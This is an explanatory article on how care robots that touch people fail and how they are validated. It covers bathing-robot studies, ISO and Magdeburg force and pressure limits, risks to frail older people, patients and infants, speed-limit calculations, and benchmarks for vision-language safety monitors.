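# From recognising a body to touching it safely: how care robots fail and how they are validated

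## Why recognising a body is not enough to touch it safely

A care robot helps a person who needs care by fetching and carrying, keeping them company, or touching and moving their body. Most designs use cameras and image-recognition software to find people and objects. The name this software gives to something in an image, such as "left forearm" or "wheelchair", is a perceptual label. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, can label almost anything in a room. *The science of human touch* (Maiolino, 2025) describes robots that easily recognise objects and cross cluttered rooms but reach their limits when they have to touch something gently. A robot can label a forearm correctly and still put its hand in the wrong place or press too hard.

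### Washing a forearm

Washing a forearm is among the simplest jobs in personal care. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm at Cornell University that soaps, rinses and dries the forearm of a person lying in bed. Once the software has labelled the forearm, the robot still needs the forearm's position in metres, a signal that the tool has touched the skin, a measure of how hard the tool is pressing, and some sign of how the person is reacting.

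A depth camera above the bed records colour and distance, and a model turns the image into a three-dimensional skeleton of joints. This gives a pose, meaning the position and orientation of a body or body part in space. The robot then moves its tool over the forearm and takes a close-up in colour and infrared, because a film of water hardly shows in an ordinary photograph but is colder than skin. A second model labels every pixel as background, dry skin, water or soap. On test images, its regions overlapped the hand-drawn ones by 94.2% on average, which is a good score for labelling. The robot plans its strokes on the flat image and uses the depth image to turn them into points in space. If the depth reading is 3 cm off, every point on the path moves by 3 cm, but the labels and their score stay the same.

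Another error arises when the person moves after the robot has located their body. The skeleton model can run twelve times a second, but RABBIT runs it only once, at the start of the treatment. If the arm shifts afterwards, the robot has still identified the forearm correctly, but the planned path leads to where it used to be. Madan and colleagues list tremors and other involuntary movements among the problems they have yet to solve.

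Errors of centimetres are normal even with far better equipment than a bedside camera. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded trained clinicians washing volunteers, using 20 motion-capture cameras and 52 markers on each volunteer. Standard body-fitting software left an average gap of 2.1 cm between the sensors in the clinician's glove and the skin they were supposed to be touching. Much of that gap came from fitting a bare-hand model to a gloved hand, so the figure does not apply directly to a camera above a bed. Correcting the fit with the touch data reduced the gap to 0.8 cm.

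RABBIT detects contact with a soft touch sensor in the robot's fingers, and software estimates the force in newtons from how the sensor's surface shifts. Touch signals are hard to interpret. In the clinicians' gloves, a thumb pressed against the palm to hold the wipe looked like contact with the patient. A drop in pressure could mean that the hand had left the skin or only that it was pressing less, and a faint rising signal could be a touch or sensor drift. Many gentle strokes fell below 0.04 N, the smallest force the gloves could register. Lakshmipathy and colleagues could tell these cases apart only by combining data on touch, movement and body shape.

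Two quantities describe how hard the tool presses. Contact force is the total push on the body, in newtons, and contact pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on, so the same force hurts more through a fingertip than through a flat sponge. Lakshmipathy and colleagues had a robot wash a mannequin's back by open-loop replay, repeating a recorded movement without using sensor readings to correct it. For most of the stroke the pressure was well above the clinician's, and the mannequin shook. Using the touch sensors to correct the movement brought the pressure much closer to the clinician's, but it also introduced a fault. Friction sometimes curled the robot's soft fingers so that the hand could not reach its target pressure, and the controller kept driving the arm into the mannequin. The team then limited how long the controller could keep trying to reach a target.

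Care robots are least equipped to sense the person's reaction. Recognising an arm doesn't reveal that reaction, because the arm gets the same label whether the person is resting it or pulling it away. RABBIT has no sensor for discomfort. Its makers asked each participant once, before the trials, whether the force felt right, and adjusted it if not. Human carers watch for a flinch or a stiffening limb, a skill hard enough to teach that Maiolino's group at Oxford built a robotic patient, Mona, for trainee therapists. Mona speaks and jerks slightly when a trainee presses on a sore spot, and it tightens or resists when a trainee moves a limb further than the simulated patient can tolerate.

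Part of the task is also hidden from the camera. One of RABBIT's twelve participants, who had multiple sclerosis, reported that the worst discomfort came from soap and water left on the underside of the arm. Reaching the underside requires a grasp, which sets where the fingers go around the limb and how tightly they close. Grasping probably takes more force than wiping. When the clinicians in the motion-capture study used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the body rather than the hand wiping it.

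### How a few centimetres become force

Robots that touch people often hold their position the way a spring does. The controller has a commanded point, and the further something pushes the hand away from it, the harder the hand pushes back. Stiffness is the strength of that spring, in newtons per metre. Compliance is the opposite: a robot's readiness to yield when it meets resistance. In the simplest case the extra push is

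F = K × x

where K is the stiffness and x is the distance between the commanded point and the place where the hand actually is.

If the depth camera places the forearm 3 cm further away than it is, the robot commands its hand to a point 3 cm inside the real arm. The skin stops the hand 3 cm short of that point, and the spring pushes against the arm. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the force is 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 N, about the weight of a three-litre bottle of water. At 300 N/m, it is 9 N. The software labelled the forearm correctly in both cases. If the camera errs the other way, the hand stops 3 cm above the arm and does not wash it, but nobody is hurt. Whether 30 N is too much depends on the body part and the person.

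This calculation assumes that the skin is rigid and that the person keeps still. Real tissue gives way, and so does a mattress. If together they act as a second spring of stiffness S, the push falls to

F = x × K × S / (K + S)

With S at 1,000 N/m, a value chosen only for illustration, the 30 N push falls to 15 N and the 9 N push to about 7 N. Softness in the body therefore reduces the force most when the robot is stiff, and least where bone lies just under the skin. But if the person shifts 2 cm towards the hand, a 3 cm error becomes 5 cm, and in the rigid case the push rises to 50 N at the higher stiffness and 15 N at the lower.

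The formula also leaves out speed, which matters at the moment of impact, and other terms that real controllers contain. RABBIT's position controller has the spring term, a term for how fast the error changes, and a term for the error accumulated over time. The accumulated term would make the push grow for as long as an arm blocked the tool. RABBIT avoids this by switching on contact from a target position to a target force in the pressing direction. That works as long as the touch sensor registers the contact, so an error in sensing touch can bring back the error in position. Because their touch sensor was cheap and sometimes noisy, Madan and colleagues also put the sponge on a plate held by four soft springs.

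A care robot also has to press firmly enough to do its job, because one that barely presses may be harmless but leave the person dirty. RABBIT is stiffer for washing and rinsing, which need firm, steady contact to get the soap off, and softer for patting the skin dry.

### What care robots do in 2026

Care robots fall into three kinds. Some fetch and carry things, and do not need to touch anyone. Others offer company or keep watch. The third kind provides physical assistance with washing, dressing, feeding, turning and lifting, which requires contact with the person.

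Watching is the only one of these that has become routine, and it is mostly done by stationary sensors. The fullest count comes from Japan, where the health ministry surveyed care providers in autumn 2025 (厚生労働省, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*, 2026). Among residential and overnight services, 47.2% had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in the 2022 fiscal year. Other devices were rarer, and many owners of transfer aids had stopped using them.

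| Device | Residential and overnight services that have it | Owners, across all services, that no longer use it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% |

The 15.8% for transfer aids overstates robots' progress, because the ministry's category consists of powered suits that a carer wears and machines that assist a carer's lift. With both, the carer still decides where the hands go and feels the person's weight shift. Money alone does not explain why homes use monitoring devices more than lifting devices. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) notes that Japanese subsidies reach 1 million yen for a transfer or bathing robot, against 300,000 yen for other devices. The same article reports a separate national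 survey of 8,955 establishments, in which 66.7% of residential homes used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used transfer aids.

Companion robots are on sale, but few institutions use them. In that second survey, 1.0% of services of all types used a conversation robot daily. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) mentions ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people, and follows a University of New Hampshire pilot of Stretch 4, a wheeled robot. Without touching him, Stretch 4 reminds a man with dementia to eat and drink and leads him through exercises by video. Robots with arms that fetch and carry are also at the trial stage. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes on a tray at a hospital in Nagoya. Humanoids that walk add another risk, because they can trip and fall on a person who cannot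 get out of the way.

Robots that touch people without a carer operating them remain research machines. A feeding robot from Cornell has spent a month in a home. In November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* that Airec, a Japanese humanoid built for nursing care, had moved a 15 kg mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory. Yet in a survey described in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 115 nursing-home workers in South Korea rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, and ranked it first among the jobs they wanted robots to do. Of 104 older people in a companion survey, 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body.

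### Why the data are scarce

Engineers wrote most of RABBIT's movements by hand, choosing the strokes and the forces. Much of robotics has moved to learned policies, which are rules that turn what a robot senses into its next movement. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) go furthest. They turn images and an instruction such as "wash the left forearm" directly into robot movements, with no separate step in which an engineer can inspect a depth value. In principle, a VLA could learn from examples to handle a flinch or a bad depth reading, but very few such examples exist. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a VLA called π0.5 with no care training completed 0.7% of its simulated bathing trials.

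Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need a robot's help are the least represented in robot datasets, and that most of those datasets come from rooms with nobody in them. Dataset sizes support this. RT-1, an early large robot policy, used about 130,000 demonstrations gathered over 17 months, and *RxBrain* (2026) draws on 2,558 hours of recordings from one type of single-arm robot alone. By comparison, *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers bathing, toileting, dressing, transfers and grooming, has 19.8 hours. Healthcare robotics as a whole has more data, but most of it is surgical. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) includes 618 hours from surgical systems and 45 from industrial arms adapted for healthcare.

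OpenRoboCare also shows how different care data are from actual care. Its 21 demonstrators were occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, and they worked on two manikins weighing 68 kg and 17 kg. Liang and colleagues chose manikins, which cannot tense up or help by shifting their weight, to represent someone who needs complete assistance. Even with manikins, clothing and lifting slings hid the markers so often that the motion-capture system lost track of the manikin's body and the therapists' hands. The team had to label body points by hand in part of the footage and train a new detector on those labels.

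When researchers do use living people, those people are usually young and healthy. In the motion-capture study, the clinicians washed six able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31. For *GRACE* (2025), eleven participants imitated four kinds of limited mobility with resistance bands, under a therapist's guidance. The rehabilitation study *Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training* (2026) recruited 24 uninjured people, with an average age of 25, who acted out three types of patient.

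There are decent reasons to have people act as patients. People with disabilities tire quickly, and sessions often need a medical specialist in the room, as the doctoral thesis *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) explains. Recording a robot's mistakes is also more dangerous when it is handling a frail person than when it is handling a box. But acting is a poor substitute for data from patients. *Physical Twins* (2026) points to muscular dystrophy and spinal muscular atrophy, in which the joints' range of motion is inconsistent and smaller than average, and argues that training data must include people with such conditions. It introduces a jointed dummy that reproduces limits like those of a patient's shoulder, so that a robot can encounter them before it touches a patient.

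RABBIT's study has the same imbalance. Eleven of its twelve participants had no mobility limitations, were 24 years old on average, and practised letting their arms go limp before the trials. The twelfth, aged 45, had lived for 26 years with multiple sclerosis, which turned the forearm palm-down, a posture the system had not been calibrated for. The robot still washed, rinsed and dried the arm, which is encouraging but is a result from only one arm.

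## Who will be touched, and how much force they can bear

A stiff robot whose camera misplaces a forearm by 3 cm can press on it with about 30 N. Most healthy adults would feel a firm push but no pain. A ninety-year-old might lose a flap of skin if the robot's sponge also dragged sideways. For a newborn, 30 N is close to their entire body weight of about 35 N. A limit in newtons therefore means little without a description of the person and the contact.

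### Describing the contact

A description of the contact needs five facts: the place on the body, the size of the area that bears the load, how long the contact lasts, whether something behind the body stops it from moving back, and whether the person can pull away or speak up. The three cases below are invented but ordinary, and their areas and times are rough.

| | Washing the forearm of a frail woman of 85 | Turning a man who has no feeling below the chest | Lifting a newborn from a cot |
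|---|---|---|---|
| Body site | Forearm, thin skin close to bone | Shoulder blade and hip | Back of the head, upper back, bottom |
| Contact area | 50 cm² (sponge) | 300 cm² (two flat hands) | 150 cm² (two cupped hands) |
| Duration | A few seconds per stroke | Up to a minute | Several minutes |
| Anything behind the body? | Mattress | Mattress and perhaps a bed rail | The other hand |
| Can the person pull away or speak? | Speaks slowly, pulls away weakly | Speaks, but cannot feel the contact or move away | Neither |

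Contact area changes the pressure most quickly. A force of 30 N through the sponge produces 0.6 N/cm². If the sponge slips and the robot presses with a 1 cm² edge of its metal holder, the same force produces 30 N/cm².

The description should also cover the places the robot might touch by mistake. If the woman's arm lies across her stomach, a sponge that misses the arm by a few centimetres lands on her abdomen, where healthy people feel pain at a lower force. The abdomen's limit then applies as well as the forearm's.

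### Limits written for factory workers

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets a maximum force for each region of the body and gives the region's stiffness, here in newtons per millimetre, and its effective mass, meaning how much of the body a collision has to set in motion. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values, some of which are below.

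| Body region | Maximum force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 30 | 3 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 50 | 75 |

The masses are based on a standing worker. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of how ISO derived its limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out that an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh of 9.8 kg counts as 75 kg, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil. Neither assumption about how the limb moves fits someone lying in bed.

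These forces are for a sustained squeeze. For most of the body, ISO allows at least twice as much in the first half second of contact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 N for the first 0.5 s and 140 N afterwards. A single collision can involve both limits, because an impact becomes a squeeze if the body cannot move back and the robot keeps going.

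It is less clear which limit applies when a robot pins someone briefly. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) found that ISO defined sustained contact in more than one way. One definition requires only that the body part cannot move, while another also requires the contact to last for an extended time. If a robot presses a forearm into a mattress for 0.3 s and then lets go, the limit is 160 N under the first definition and 320 N under the second. People who need care spend much of the day with a mattress or chair behind them, so a care robot's designers would be wise to use the lower limit.

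Contact area brings in a second limit, on pressure. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report on pain experiments in Magdeburg, describe how the two limits fit together. For small areas the permitted force rises in proportion to the area:

F = p × A

where p is the pressure limit and A the contact area. Once the area reaches a certain size, the force limit takes over and a larger pad earns nothing more. Behrens and Pliske explain this by the way nerves add up pain in the spinal cord, where many weak signals from a wide area can hurt as much as a few strong ones from a small spot. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² lets a robot move twice as fast, but that holds only on the rising part of the curve. A big soft pad does not justify an unlimited push.

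The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the contents of ISO/TS 15066 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The force and pressure limits are now in Annex M of the second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, and Zanella and colleagues found that ISO had carried them over unchanged. ISO 10218 is still a standard for industry. ISO also excluded non-industrial robots from the scope of the 2016 document, though it added that the principles could be useful elsewhere. Applying these limits to a care robot therefore means using them outside the setting they were written for.

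### How researchers measured the onset of pain

ISO's pressure limits are based on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) acknowledge in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that its force limits and tissue stiffnesses came from a survey of earlier literature and that nobody had checked them on volunteers.

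The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg ran the missing experiments on 112 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. For a slow squeeze, the experimenters strapped the body part into a rigid socket and turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the skin. When the pressure began to hurt slightly, the volunteer fully pressed a handheld switch and the rod sprang back. For impacts, the experimenters swung a pendulum weighing roughly 6 or 16 kg into the body, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. They used two probes, a 14 mm aluminium block with rounded edges and a foam disc 30 mm across. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense up before each contact.

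The experiments produced about 29,000 measurements and no injury that the insurer had to pay for. On the abdomen, the foam disc began to hurt at 43 N on average in a slow squeeze and at 65 N in an impact, a ratio of about 1.5, where ISO's rule assumes at least 2. The team's limits for a slow, blunt squeeze were also well below ISO's. They were 100 N for the forearm and upper-arm muscles, where ISO allows 160 and 150 N, and 60 N for the abdomen, where ISO allows 110 N. The institute's funder, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), says in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the standards committees have the results for the next revision. The 2025 edition of ISO's standard still has the older numbers.

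The team set the 60 N limit at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three in four people like them would already have felt some pain by the time the force reached it. The average threshold was lower, at 43 N. The limit may be reasonable in a factory, where contact is an accident and the worker steps back, but someone whom a robot washes every morning would meet it far more often.

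The choice of volunteers matters just as much. They were of working age, with group averages between 36 and 42 years, and 68 of the 112 were men. Physicians turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results, and did not allow tests on the lower backs of three people they accepted. They allowed no tests on anyone's neck, because a load there could disturb nerves that control vital functions and make the volunteer faint. ISO nevertheless lists 150 N for the neck, the same as for the upper arm. Designers of care robots would do better to treat the neck as a place the robot must not press.

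The method also depends on a person who can feel the probe, recognise pain and press a switch or say a word. Many of the people a care robot would touch lack at least one of those abilities.

### Frail older people

*Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that frail older people often have osteoporosis and weak muscles, and that some have trouble expressing what they want through speech or movement. Each of these problems weakens a different assumption behind the pain limits.

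Every kind of physical care touches the skin. With age, its outer layer becomes less firmly anchored to the layer below, and long courses of steroid medicine thin it further. A sideways drag from a sponge, a sleeve or a strip of adhesive tape can then separate the layers, leaving a wound called a skin tear. The Magdeburg squeeze machine pushed straight into the skin and measured force only in that direction, so its limits don't cover dragging. A robot could stay under 100 N on the forearm throughout a wash and still tear the skin. ISO's draft report on contact between machines and people, *Safety of machinery* (2025), has a separate class for contacts that combine pressing and shear, but the draft went back to its committee and remains unpublished.

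Bones fail in a different way. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis when bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults, and people with severe osteoporosis can break a bone while someone turns them in bed. Such a break may depend mostly on leverage rather than on how hard the hand presses on the skin. Suppose a robot pushes sideways on the wrist with 35 N while the upper arm cannot turn and the elbow is bent at a right angle. If the forearm is 25 cm long, the push twists the upper-arm bone with a torque of 35 × 0.25, or about 9 N·m. The same push close to the elbow produces less than 2 N·m. The sensor at the robot's hand shows the same reading in both cases, so a limit on contact force alone would allow both pushes or neither. The robot also needs the limb's pose to work out where along the limb it is pushing.

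The third problem is how long the force lasts. Pressure injuries, also called bedsores, develop when pressure and shear deform tissue and cut off its blood supply for too long, often over the heels, hips and base of the spine. Textbooks usually put the pressure that closes the skin's smallest blood vessels at about 32 mmHg, or 0.4 N/cm², though the value varies with the person and the part of the body. The Magdeburg limit for pressing the small metal block into the forearm is about 50 N/cm², more than a hundred times higher, but it describes pain over seconds rather than damage over hours. A sponge at 0.6 N/cm² does no harm in a three-second stroke, but an arm support that presses that hard on the same spot all night might.

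A robot that holds someone therefore needs to track how long it applies force, as well as how much. Nurses have traditionally turned people about every two hours if they cannot turn themselves, and checked their skin each time. If a robot takes over the turning, it must also check the skin, or someone else must do it.

### Patients

Illness and injury add hazards that have little to do with age. Many hospital patients have a drip in the arm, a urinary catheter, a feeding tube or a breathing tube. A robot can pull one of these out with its elbow while its hand rests gently on the right part of the body, without pressing hard on the skin. A camera system that labels the forearm correctly may still miss the tube beside it, because depth cameras detect thin, transparent objects poorly. Force limits for these patients have to cover pulling on the tubes, and a description of the contact has to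 include where each tube runs and how much slack it has.

Spasms are common after a stroke or spinal cord injury and in multiple sclerosis. In spasticity, a muscle resists stretching more strongly the faster it is stretched, so moving the limb slowly reduces the force the robot needs. A sudden spasm is harder to plan for, because the person's own muscles supply the force. If a leg kicks 10 cm against a robot that holds its position with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the push reaches 100 N. At 300 N/m it reaches 30 N. Tests on a limp mannequin don't reproduce spasms, so a robot may pass them all and still fail when a person has one.

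Limits based on pain do not protect people who have lost sensation. Diabetes can damage the nerves of the feet, and doctors test for this with a nylon filament that bends at a force of about 0.1 N. Someone who cannot feel the filament has lost protective sensation in the foot and may not notice a crease in a sock or a robot's finger. After a spinal cord injury, a person may feel nothing below the injury, so they may truthfully say that a harmful contact doesn't hurt. In people with an injury at chest height or above, a stimulus they cannot feel, such as a blocked catheter or a pinched fold of skin, can still set off a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A robot that handles such a patient needs limits on pressure and contact time, and someone who watches for headache, sweating and flushing.

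Patients who can feel also differ from one day to the next. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* notes that the pain threshold varies between people and in the same person at different times. These findings are about people in general, and medication, fever and a fresh surgical wound would presumably widen the variation in patients, so a force limit that suited a patient one day may need changing the next.

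### Infants

Unlike a small adult, a newborn has a head that makes up about a quarter of the body's length, and neck muscles that usually cannot hold it steady until the age of about four months. Whoever lifts the baby has to support the head and trunk together. If a robot moves the trunk and the head lags behind, the neck bends, even if the robot's hands press very lightly. How fast the hands start and stop therefore matters as well as how hard they press.

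An infant's skull is soft too. Its bones are separate plates with gaps between them, and the largest gap, on top of the head, usually stays open for a year or more. ISO's 130 N limit for the skull and forehead was set for workers, whose skull bones have fused. Hardly any force is needed to stop an infant from breathing, which can happen when a soft pad covers the nose and mouth or a hold folds the chin onto the chest.

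Infants cannot report pain, so the Magdeburg method could not work on them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. Nurses instead score an infant's pain from its face, cry, leg movements and response to comfort. This takes skill, and hunger or cold can produce much the same signs.

Few automated devices handle infants. The SNOO, a motorised bassinet sold in the United States, rocks a baby lying on their back, clipped into a swaddle. Calmer, a prototype from researchers in Vancouver, is a platform that rises and falls beneath a premature baby to imitate a parent's breathing. With both, a parent or nurse puts the baby in place and the machine only moves the surface underneath. Neither device has to find the head, choose a grip or carry the baby.

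There appears to be no published test of a robot picking up, carrying, turning or washing a living infant, and no force limit for a robot that would do so. Even the lighter dummies in the OpenRoboCare recordings and the Airec lift weigh about as much as a four-year-old, while a newborn weighs three or four kilograms. Current evidence does not support robots lifting or washing infants autonomously, however well they recognise them.

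Researchers could still set a limit by measuring what experienced nurses and parents do with their hands, much as Lakshmipathy and colleagues measured clinicians washing adults. This would give a range of forces, areas and accelerations that babies tolerate every day. It would not show where harm begins, but a robot that stayed inside the range would at least be doing what people already do safely.

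### How far to discount the limits

There is a good case for cutting the healthy-adult limits before a robot touches anyone in these groups. The limits allow some pain even in the people who supplied the data. Small studies suggest that a healthy adult bruises at roughly three times the force at which pain begins, so they have time to step back before they are injured. That margin may be far smaller in someone with fragile skin, and someone with numb skin gets no warning.

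The size of the cut is harder to justify. The bathing benchmark by He and colleagues uses 35% of the Magdeburg limits (35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen). They describe this factor as a conservative choice that they had not precisely calibrated. Nobody has measured how pain or injury thresholds in frail people compare with those in the Magdeburg volunteers, so 35% could be too strict for some people and too generous for others. For infants, there is no comparison from which to work out a percentage.

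A lower force limit does not prevent harm from shear, leverage, a snagged tube or a blocked airway, and it can make necessary care impossible. The thigh of an average man weighs 9.8 kg, so holding it up takes about 96 N, far above a 35 N limit. A 4 kg baby needs 39 N of support, which is more than the discounted abdomen limit allows at a single point. Spread over two cupped hands with an area of 150 cm², that 39 N is less than 0.3 N/cm², but on four fingertips of 1 cm² each it is about 10 N/cm².

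It makes sense to treat two kinds of contact separately. A collision, or a push in the wrong place, should have a strict force limit, because no care depends on it. When a robot supports part of the body's weight, that weight determines the force, so the limits should be on pressure, time and how far the joints bend. People who can feel and speak are the best source on how much force they can bear. A robot can start well below the discounted figure and press harder only when they agree. Because thresholds vary so much, the robot should ask at the start of every session, and not just once, as RABBIT's makers did.

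### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot keep to a force limit at the moment of impact, because the force has already reached the body by the time a sensor registers it. ISO therefore converts the limit into a maximum speed before contact, modelling the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue.

When the robot hits the body, it slows down and the body part speeds up until they move together. At that moment the tissue is at its most squeezed. The energy that has gone into the squeeze is

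½ × m × v²

where v is the robot's speed just before contact and m is a combined mass given by

1/m = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with a force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

v = F / √(m × k)

When a robot hand bumps into someone's abdomen, the peak force is estimated as the hand's speed times √(mk), where m is the combined effective mass of robot and abdomen and k is the abdomen's stiffness. ISO's table gives the abdomen an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 10 N/mm, or 10,000 N/m. ISO estimates the robot's mass as half its moving parts plus whatever it carries, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg tool counts as 10 kg. Since 1/m = 1/40 + 1/10, m is 8 kg, and √(8 × 10,000) is about 283. The hand can therefore move at up to 60/283, or 0.21 m/s, under the Magdeburg limit of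 60 N, but only 0.07 m/s under the discounted limit of 21 N. At 0.07 m/s, it takes about seven seconds to travel half a metre.

The calculation assumes that the body can move away. If a mattress or chair back stops it, the person's mass is effectively infinite, so m is the robot's 10 kg. Zanella and colleagues recommend this version whenever the body cannot recoil, a case ISO's formula does not cover.

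| Force limit on the abdomen | Body free to move back | Body held in place |
|---|---|---|
| 110 N (ISO/TS 15066) | 0.39 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 60 N (Magdeburg) | 0.21 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 21 N (discounted) | 0.07 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

Whether the body part can move freely makes little difference for the abdomen, because the trunk is already heavy, but a large difference for a forearm. With an effective mass of 2 kg, a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a 35 N limit, the allowed speed is 0.14 m/s for a free arm and only 0.06 m/s for an arm lying on a firm surface. A bathing robot that used the free-arm speed would apply more than twice the force limit to an arm that cannot move. A soft mattress falls between the two cases.

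The inputs are also questionable. The 10 N/mm comes from the literature survey, while the 60 N comes from the later experiments, and Behrens and Zimmermann warn that testing robots with the new limits and the old stiffnesses would give wrong results. Their own measurements show that tissue starts soft and then stiffens, which a single stiffness value cannot represent. If the abdomen were twice as stiff as ISO assumes, the 21 N limit would allow about 0.05 m/s instead of 0.07 m/s. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO's rule for the robot's mass often overestimates it, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but underestimates it in some arm positions, which permits too much speed.

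A correct speed limit limits only the force of the initial impact. If the robot's motors keep pushing after contact, the force keeps rising. Even at 0.07 m/s, a stiff robot with a 3 cm depth error can build up most of its 30 N push in about 0.4 s. A slow robot therefore also needs to be compliant, or to detect the contact and stop.

For infants, the formula can raise the speed limit when it should lower it. Replacing the adult's 40 kg with a baby's 4 kg, and leaving everything else unchanged, reduces the combined mass from 8 kg to about 2.9 kg and raises the speed allowed by the 21 N limit from 0.07 to 0.12 m/s. The limit rises because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily, so its tissue is squeezed less. But the baby moves because the collision throws it. At the moment of greatest squeeze, the adult's trunk is moving at a fifth of the robot's original speed, while the baby is moving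 at about seven tenths of it, and the baby's neck cannot hold up its head.

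## Testing whether the robot knows where bodies are

A speed limit near the abdomen does not protect a person if the robot misjudges where the abdomen is. A robot can label the abdomen correctly and still get its position wrong, so testers have to measure spatial judgement separately, by comparing the robot's estimates with reference values from a tape measure, a motion-capture system or a simulator.

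### Four things to measure

The simplest test checks whether the model can judge distance. The tester marks two regions in an image, asks how many metres apart they are and compares the answer with the true distance. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) does this with VLMs and also measures how much a model's answers cluster on a few values. The second measurement matters because a model that always answers "1.5 m" can look fairly accurate in a room where most things are about that far apart.

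A test of present contact checks whether the system can tell that the robot is touching something now. The correct answers have to come from a sensor or a simulator, because a light touch causes almost no visible change.

For contact about to happen, timing counts as much as the answer. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, give the shortest useful warning as

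T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

where the braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. Suppose a robot rolls towards a bed at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 s to stop. If the monitor takes 1 s to answer and the designer wants 0.3 s to spare, the warning has to come 1.8 s before contact. A slow hand gains less than one might expect, because the reaction time remains. At 0.07 m/s, the speed that the discounted limit for the abdomen allows, a hand still travels 7 cm while the monitor works out its answer.

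The last test covers near misses, where the robot passes close to someone without touching them. A care robot works within arm's reach of people, so a monitor that treats closeness as danger would stop it constantly. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests for this mistake with 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, some dangerous and some that only look dangerous.

### Why accuracy is a poor score

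Suppose a test has ten clips, and the robot is safe in six, touching a wall in two and touching a person in two. A monitor that always outputs "safe" is right in 60% of the clips but useless, because it misses every contact.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each of the three answers, the tester works out precision (how often the monitor was right when it gave that answer) and recall (how many of the true cases it found), and combines them:

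F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "safe", precision is 0.6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75. F1 is zero for both kinds of contact. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, or 0.25. If the monitor also detects one of the two touches on a person, accuracy rises only from 60% to 70%, while macro-F1 nearly doubles to 0.49.

Real monitors behave much like the useless one. Farooq and colleagues gave three small open VLMs 34,912 frames from the cameras of wheeled robots and asked them to classify each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, while answering "safe" to every frame would have scored 71.6%. No version of any model found more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, about 15 out of 1,419.

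### How TouchSafeBench works

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, which tests present contact, imminent contact and near misses together. It runs in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes. A virtual Spot, a four-legged robot about 1 m long with a camera on its gripper, either follows a walking person or moves objects in the same room. Combining 49 scenes, two activities, ten random starts and three human figures gives 2,940 episodes. The simulator logs every contact, so nobody has to judge touches by eye.

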